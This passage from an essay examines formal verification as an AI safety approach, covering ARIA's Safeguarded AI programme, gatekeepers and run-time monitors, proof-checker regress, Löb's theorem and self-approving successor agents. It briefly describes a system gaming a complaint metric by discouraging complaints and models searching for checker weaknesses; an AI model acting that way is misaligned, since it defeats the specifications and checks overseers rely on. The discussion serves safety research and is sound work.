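If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, a proof a thousand times stronger barely lowers the upper limit on overall risk, whereas halving that chance nearly halves the limit. The true risk may be far lower, since many modelling errors do no harm, but a guarantee can't rely on that without evidence.

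The 1% has to come from experience or expert judgement, because no proof about a model can show how likely the model is to be wrong. Experience of rare events accumulates slowly. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure, and the result would apply only to similar roads and traffic.

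### Provably compliant hardware

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who are also among the 17 authors, made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it as a plan to build *provably compliant systems*, whose proofs also cover the physics of the machine. One reason is that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, rapidly rereading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, which no proof about the software would reveal.

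The lowest layer would consist of simple devices, such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these devices into larger systems, and the proof for each system would use the proofs for its parts. This approach requires a world model at level 4. Physics is incomplete, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider the best current theories accurate for everything that happens in a computer. The specification would have to require the system to stay within conditions where those theories hold.

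Several of the suggested applications have short specifications:

- A computer that no one can log into without the right credentials
- A DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens
- AI chips that work only in a permitted place, stop working after a set time or obey a remote off switch
- Sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys

These are much more modest than a proof that an AI system is harmless, and they could limit the damage even from a system about which nobody has proved anything. But deriving a chip's behaviour from physics would require immense calculations. A proof about a design also doesn't show that the factory followed it, and the proofs for seL4 and other verified software have the same gap.

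### How ARIA's programme has changed

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its home page. It began in 2024 with David Dalrymple as director and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which blocks any action without a valid proof of safety.

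The programme was to have three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams joined the applications strand. One of the programme's teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

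In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team, just before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as expecting general AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to the tools. It later also cancelled the next round of applications in physical systems, but let existing projects finish. ARIA had wanted to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots, on the hypothesis that developers might not release dangerous models openly. It now regards that hypothesis as false. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

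The applications are now mainly in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), divides the work into eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results. The attacks are necessary because the specification may be incomplete, the assumptions about attackers may be too narrow, and parts of the trusted computing base may fail.

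The change makes the world model much easier to write, because for most software the model has to describe a processor and the messages an attacker might send, rather than a power grid and its customers. ARIA limits its claims to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a machine. This excludes tricking employees, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels. Pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks by the estimate ARIA uses, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

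By December 2026 the programme had funded at least 18 theory projects, most of them on mathematical languages for world models and specifications. Its home page describes models, tools and new projects, but no finished safety certificate for a system in use.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In a 2024 essay on the limitations of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and such data are rarely available.

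Learned models don't obviously fill the gap. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that developers design them to predict, whereas safety depends on what would happen if conditions changed. For instance, fog might coincide with few serious crashes in records of human driving because people slow down. A model that learned only this correlation could wrongly predict that fog is safe for a car that doesn't slow down.

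Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty, and that every safety method makes assumptions about the world. A formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. This is a fair defence of world models, but stating an assumption explicitly doesn't make it more likely to be true.

They also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate enough models of the world must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a dangerous system only needs to predict the consequences of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might follow from every action the system could take.

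Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by allowing for many kinds of behaviour instead of predicting one. A system proved safe under such a model has to be more cautious. Suppose a pedestrian may step towards the road at any moment at 2 metres per second. A car travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 1.7 seconds to stop, and the pedestrian can cover 3.3 metres in that time. To guarantee that it never hits anyone, the car would have to slow down whenever a person stood just ahead and within about 3 metres of its path, which on many streets would be almost all the time.

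The approach therefore looks most promising in settings that people have built to be predictable, such as a computer, a warehouse or a closed railway line. Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples, which vary widely in how predictable their settings are. One is translating programs from C to Rust, where the world model consists of the permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities. Another is an AI system that stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems, for which no model comes close to supporting a proof.

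### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs from its weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

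Designers often use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. Complaints may track harm well under ordinary conditions, but a system under strong pressure to reduce them might do so by discouraging people from complaining. More capable systems therefore need more accurate specifications.

A specification can also be too cautious. If it forbids the system from causing any change that somebody might regret, the easiest way to comply is to do nothing.

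The usual reply is to specify less. Engineers already write precise safety rules for aircraft controllers and medical devices. Specifying the whole system instead of each part also helps. Nobody can formally define correct pedestrian recognition, but "the car does not hit anything" is easier to state because it refers only to positions. AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two versions give different results.

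How well this works depends on how much the short specification leaves out. "Makes no sequence on this list" is a precise rule for a DNA synthesiser, and a proof that the machine follows it would be valuable, but someone could still do harm with a sequence missing from the list. "Makes nothing that could help to create a pathogen" is closer to what people want, but it requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease. For a general-purpose chatbot, the main effect to control is its influence on people, and there isn't even a good narrow rule for that.

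### Can anyone prove things about large networks?

Verifiers that produce proofs have handled networks with under a million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. Dalrymple and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their definition allows the proof to be about the AI system's output. In the translation example, a language model rewrites a C program in Rust, and the proof shows that the two programs behave alike, so nothing has to be proved about the language model itself.

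Tegmark and Omohundro suggest replacing the network with ordinary code. An AI system could write the code directly, or researchers could extract the method a trained network has learned and turn it into a program. Extraction has a good chance of working where the network has learned something compact, such as a rule for steering, but there may be no comparably short program for recognising faces or answering questions.

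Ammann describes a system for cases where a large network has to make decisions continuously. The network is the main controller, and the system also has a monitor and a backup controller. In a car, the network could drive without restriction while the gap in front was longer than the stopping distance. If its next command would make the gap too short, the monitor would switch to a backup that brakes. The proof covers the monitor, the backup and the world model, all of which can be simple, and it holds whatever the network does. But the monitor still needs a measurement of the gap. If that comes from a camera and another neural network, part of the original difficulty returns.

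This reply is strong for programs, designs and physical controls, but weak for open-ended conversation, because no one knows how to write the monitor for it.

### Does the proof stay valid after deployment?

A world model can become inaccurate as roads wear out, customers change their habits, or somebody replaces a part. Dalrymple and colleagues tell designers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will itself change them. By their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

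The guaranteed probability of safety falls quickly over time. For a controller that acts once a second with ε at one in a million, it is 91.7% after a day and practically zero after a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion.

The main reply is *run-time monitoring*, which compares sensor readings with what the world model allows. In 15 minutes, the drone's model predicts about 300 gusts that push it closer to the power line. If the true probability is 0.4, there will be about 360, which is far too many to be due to chance. In the first minute, the expected counts are only 20 and 24, which no monitor could reliably tell apart. Monitoring can therefore detect a lasting error in the model, but may detect a sudden one too late.

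The system also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor raises an alarm. A car can usually stop and a factory robot can switch itself off, but an aircraft in flight or a hospital ventilator has to keep running, so its backup controller has to work in conditions that the model didn't predict.

Ammann points out that outsiders also need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them. For software, they can compare the installed file with the one in the proof. For machines, someone has to inspect the parts or rely on the kind of tamper-detecting hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

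### What cheaper proofs change

The labor needed for formal verification used to be an objection in its own right. ARIA's call for proposals estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, and CompCert six person-years. AI has largely removed this objection for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the reference implementation of Signal, a widely used protocol for encrypted messages. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof that the unmodified machine code has key security properties, such as keeping past messages secret if an attacker later steals a key.

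Those proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and formal descriptions of the processor, and an error in those lines could make the result meaningless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude from their work at a verification company that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Ammann expects the same, and part of ARIA's programme develops ways for people to audit specifications that AI agents help to write.

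In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues imagined a specialised AI system trained only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would lack the knowledge of the world needed to be dangerous. Instead, general-purpose models have become good at writing proofs. This hardly matters for the proofs themselves, because a sound checker gives the same guarantee whatever system wrote them. It matters more if the same AI also drafts the world model or the specification, because a checker can't detect that a hazard is missing from either.

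AI can still reduce the 1% doubt. Agents can search for hazards a model omits, compare the model with years of recorded data, and attack the finished system, as ARIA's independent team does. Each error they find makes the next version more reliable. But evidence that a model fits the world has to come from measurements of the world, and AI can't shorten the wait for events that happen once in several years.

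## Where the chain of checkers can stop

A verified checker comes with a proof of its own soundness, but something else has to check that proof. In a letter published in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), Harvey Abramson imagined a program verifier for the language Euclid that was itself written in Euclid, and asked whether anyone would believe it if it was run on its own code and returned "Verified". A higher-level verifier could check the first one, but it would need checking too, "and so on, ad infinitum". Abramson was supporting *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which argued that proofs about programs would never give people much confidence in those programs.

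### The regress of checkers

Abramson's worry amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Nobody should accept a certificate without a checker they trust.
2. Nobody should trust a checker without verifying it.
3. Verifying a checker takes another checker.

If every checker must be verified before it is trusted, the chain of checkers must run on forever, circle back to an earlier checker or stop at one that nobody has verified. Nobody can complete an endless chain. A circle proves little, because a faulty checker may approve itself. Stopping at an unverified checker breaks the requirement. It seems to follow that nobody should accept any certificate.

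The premise about certificates is reasonable if "checker" includes a person multiplying 7 by 13 with a pencil. The premise about trust is the weak one if "verifying" a checker means proving it correct. People can also trust a checker because they have read its code or seen it reject every bad proof in a large test suite. These grounds are weaker than a proof, but the chain can end with them. If "verifying" includes reading and testing, the chain can still end there, because verifying a checker no longer requires another checker that needs its own proof.

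The argument also leaves out what a chain achieves before it ends. For example, the proof checker in Sun's Linux patches had bugs, but replacing it with a verified checker was far easier than verifying the whole solver would have been.

### Carroll's tortoise

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, in which the same kind of regress appears within a single step of logic. The Tortoise accepts two statements:

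- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but does not yet accept Z, that the two sides of a triangle are equal to each other. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise lets him write this down as a further premise, C, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs the Tortoise to grant that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, so he writes that down as D. He keeps adding premises in this way and never gets the Tortoise to accept Z.

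The usual lesson is that a rule of inference differs from a premise because someone has to apply it. A certificate can contain any number of written rules, but they are only data until a checker's code applies them. That code has to run without first needing a proof that it is allowed to run.

Carroll's dialogue shows that anyone who demands a further justification before every application of a rule can never draw a conclusion, including the conclusion that nobody should accept certificates. The dialogue doesn't show that any particular rule is correct, since a checker can apply a faulty rule as easily as a correct one.

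### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out

A checker might seem able to end the chain by proving itself sound. Two theorems of logic rule this out in its full form.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) establishes that a consistent theory strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem covers theories whose axioms a program can list. Grigoryan (2026) calls these theories "effectively axiomatized" in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*. The proof assistants described so far all use logics of this kind.

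To prove the theorem for a theory T, Gödel in effect wrote a proof checker in arithmetic, so that sentences of T could describe T's own proofs. He then constructed a sentence G that means "T does not prove G". If T proved G, the checker would accept that proof, and T could prove by calculation that it does. T would then prove "T proves G", which is the negation of G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G.

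A proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent theory can prove every statement, including that one.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is more general. T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T can prove P itself. For example, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if T can prove the conjecture.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proved "if T proves P, then P" but did not prove P. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom and call the new theory U. U is consistent, because a contradiction in U would amount to a proof of P in T. U proves that P is false, so it also proves that T does not prove P. But then U proves its own consistency, which is impossible for a consistent theory by Gödel's theorem.

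So a consistent theory cannot prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. A stronger theory can still prove a weaker one consistent, and a theory can still prove that a program follows certain rules, even if it cannot prove that the rules are sound.

### HOL Light's proofs about itself

Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used both options. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is about 400 lines of code. HOL Light could not prove its own logic consistent, so Harrison used it to prove two similar results:

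- The logic is consistent without its axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite type exists.
- The full logic is consistent if one adds an axiom that a certain very large set exists.

Each proof builds a model that interprets every type as a set. Without the axiom of infinity, every basic type can be finite, and the model fits inside the whole numbers. With the axiom, the model needs the set of whole numbers, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL Light cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold all of these, so Harrison added an axiom that such a set exists, which standard set theory already implies.

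Anyone who doubts HOL Light's logic gains little from the result with the extra axiom, because the stronger logic is at least as doubtful. But Harrison was mainly worried about the code. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables, and such bugs cause contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity.

For example, a function might take an input called x but always return a different variable, also called x, that has another type. If a user then makes the two types the same, the kernel has to rename one of the variables, or they merge and the function returns its input instead. Harrison proved that the kernel's renaming method is correct.

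The proofs covered a simplified model of the kernel that left out the rules for making definitions and several features of the programming language OCaml. One of these features, a known weakness, allowed programs to change a piece of text after creating it, including the names inside a formula. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later covered definitions and produced a verified implementation of the kernel.

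A bug in HOL Light could also have made it accept a faulty proof of its own soundness. Harrison considers it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would happen to affect this proof. HOL Light can export the proof for Isabelle/HOL to recheck. This avoids the circularity, but only by adding another checker to the chain.

### An AI agent that approves its successor by proof

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a similar problem for AI systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a theory T that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains the general question of how an agent can trust that its successors, and theirs in turn, will keep its goals.

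The agent can examine the successor's code and prove that it will act only when T proves the action safe. But to approve the successor, the agent must prove that those actions will *be* safe. It cannot foresee each action and prove it safe separately, so it needs the general principle that whatever T proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this principle, a difficulty known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

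The agent could use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T1 be T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T10 can approve a successor that reasons in T9. But each generation has a weaker theory than the one before, and the tenth successor, with only T0, cannot approve another successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored other solutions, but each had drawbacks.

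A weaker requirement would let the agent approve any successor that it proves will act only on proofs in T, without claiming that T is sound. The designers who chose T would then be responsible for that claim. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, similarly proposes assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the rest of the system becomes very powerful.

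In *Understanding Trust*, Demski adds that a desirable property usually does not pass to successors on its own. If the argument for it relies on other properties of the agent, those properties must persist too. Today's AI agents don't choose their actions by proving them safe, so the Löbian obstacle is a theoretical problem for now.

### Milawa's eleven levels

Jared Davis's 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, shows how far trust in a very simple checker can extend. Its program, Milawa, has a series of eleven proof checkers, called levels. Level 1 accepts only primitive steps of logic and has about 800 lines of code, while Level 11 can apply whole sequences of automatic proof methods in one step and has code far too complicated to judge by reading.

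Level 1's *cut* rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Level 1 has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", so a proof must include "not A or A", which Level 1 always accepts, and then apply cut with A in place of C. Level 2 accepts the swap as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts.

Milawa switches to a new level only after the current level has accepted a proof of the new level's *fidelity claim*. This is the claim that whenever the new level accepts a proof of a formula, a Level 1 proof of that formula exists. The claim holds for the swap because the two steps above can always replace the swap.

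Level 1 therefore checks the fidelity of Level 2, Level 2 checks that of Level 3, and so on. If everything Level 1 accepts is true, then the fidelity claim for Level 2 is true, and so is everything that Level 2 accepts. The same reasoning extends to Level 11. Davis used Level 11 to find the fidelity proofs, but nobody has to trust Level 11 to trust the proofs, because the lower levels check them.

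The intermediate levels are necessary because primitive proofs are so long. Even the Level 1 proof of Level 2's fidelity is 1.7 gigabytes. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) compares the sizes of proofs of a single theorem at different levels, in millions of pairs, the units from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | What it adds | Proof size | Checking time |
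|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules | Too large to build with 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | Basic logical shortcuts | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| 7 | Splitting a problem into cases | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | Simplifying with known equations | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | Under 3 minutes |

Löb's theorem does not prevent any of this, because a fidelity claim is about what Level 1 would accept, not what is true. Milawa cannot prove in general that whatever Level 1 accepts is true. Davis left that judgment to people, who can read the code and a conventional proof that the rules are sound.

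Moore points out in *Milawa* that the Level 1 proof of a theorem only has to exist; nobody has to generate it. This saves an enormous amount of work, but a user who distrusts the higher levels may be unable to get the Level 1 proof, because it could be too large for any computer.

Davis and Myreen then extended the chain below Level 1. They used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its kernel follows the logic, and that a specially written Lisp system runs the kernel correctly as machine code. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out the soundness proof. Building and verifying Milawa and the Lisp system took about four person-years. Davis and Myreen acknowledge that a sceptic could still doubt HOL4, their description of the processor, the operating system, or their definition of what Milawa's formulas mean.

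### Axioms, short programs and long use

Every formal proof starts from axioms, so a chain of checkers has to stop at some axioms, whatever else it relies on. Mathematicians accept the usual axioms because they seem plausible and a century of work has revealed no contradiction. Proving them consistent in a stronger theory only moves the question to that theory's axioms. Con-leche's proof, for instance, assumes set theory is consistent. But good axioms don't protect against programming mistakes, which caused Lean's kernel bugs in 2026.

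Stopping at a program that people can read addresses such mistakes, but reading is fallible. Davis wrote Milawa's 1,700-line kernel to be obviously correct, and many careful people examined it. The work with HOL4 still uncovered two bugs. One was a harmless omission from a table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Both were also in the printed dissertation. Davis and Myreen see no way to derive a false statement from either bug, so the readers were apparently right that the kernel was sound. LEDA's matching checker, however, was unsound even though it fitted on half a page.

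Running several different checkers can expose mistakes that readers miss. Davis checked the Milawa proofs on four computers with several Lisp systems. Some runs crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. Because all the runs used the same Milawa code, their agreement was evidence about the underlying software and hardware, not about Milawa's rules. Even separately written checkers can share mistakes, as happened with the Lean bugs.

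When two checkers disagree, it may be unclear which is wrong. De Millo and colleagues describe American and Japanese groups of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The two groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. Machine-checkable proofs make such disputes easier to resolve, because one can look for the first step on which the checkers differ.

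A long record of use is further evidence that a checker is reliable. If people have relied on 30,000 theorems that a checker accepted and none has turned out to be false, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 of the theorems it accepts are false. This assumes that the 30,000 are typical and that someone would have noticed a false one. In slides from a 2006 talk, Harrison describes the view that bugs in provers are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results, and that mistakes in specifications and models are more likely.

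This is reasonable when people write proofs in good faith. It is much less reassuring when an attacker or an AI model searches for a weakness, because the proofs they produce are not typical. Lean's kernel had been in wide use for years before Selsam's searches found, within weeks, several ways to prove False.

### Proof as a social process

De Millo and colleagues thought that confidence in mathematics comes from a community rather than from formal logic. A mathematician explains a new proof to others, writes it up if they find it interesting, and sends it to a journal. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. When a mistake comes to light, it is because other mathematicians found it, which can take a long time. Alfred Kempe's flawed 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years.

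They argued that a formal proof about a program cannot go through this process. Such a proof is so long, dull and practically unreadable that nobody explains it to a colleague or builds on its ideas. People can only believe it blindly or not at all. They concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

Leslie Lamport replied in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that its correctness is not decided by "a general election". He noted that the same issue of the journal contained a two-page policy on publishing programs, which covered indentation and comments but did not require anyone to show that a program was correct. Lamport later complained that De Millo and colleagues had presented a choice between sensible engineering without verification and the unrealistic hopes of verification's most naive supporters.

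The argument also assumes that people have to scrutinise every proof. They can instead scrutinise a proof checker once and then rely on it for millions of proofs that nobody reads. Mathematicians also reuse and generalise the theorems in Lean's library, much as De Millo and colleagues said they do with ordinary theorems. Georges Gonthier completed a Coq proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

The social account is still partly right. People have to judge whether a formal statement means what its author claims, and no one learns why a theorem is true from a proof of 13 million lines. Scrutiny also depends on how many people examine a tool. Lean has thousands of users and dozens of checkers, but a specialised verifier may have only a handful of users who understand its code.

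The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about an abstract program, whereas a running program is a physical process, so no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. Ten computer scientists signed an angry letter to the journal that published the article. Fetzer's point is correct, and Thompson's warnings about compilers and microcode illustrate it, but it limits what proofs can do without making them useless. Davis and Myreen separate the exact question of what a program would do on a processor that follows its instructions, which a proof can answer, from the inexact question of whether a real processor follows them, which needs physical evidence.

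Communities can also disagree about what counts as a proof. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells the history of VIPER, a microprocessor that British government researchers designed for uses where failure could be deadly. Its promoters said its design had a mathematical proof of correctness, but critics considered the proof incomplete. Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, but went into liquidation before a court could rule on what "proof" meant. With a complete machine-checkable proof, both sides could have run a checker to settle whether it was valid, though they could still have argued about whether its specification described the chip Charter had paid for.
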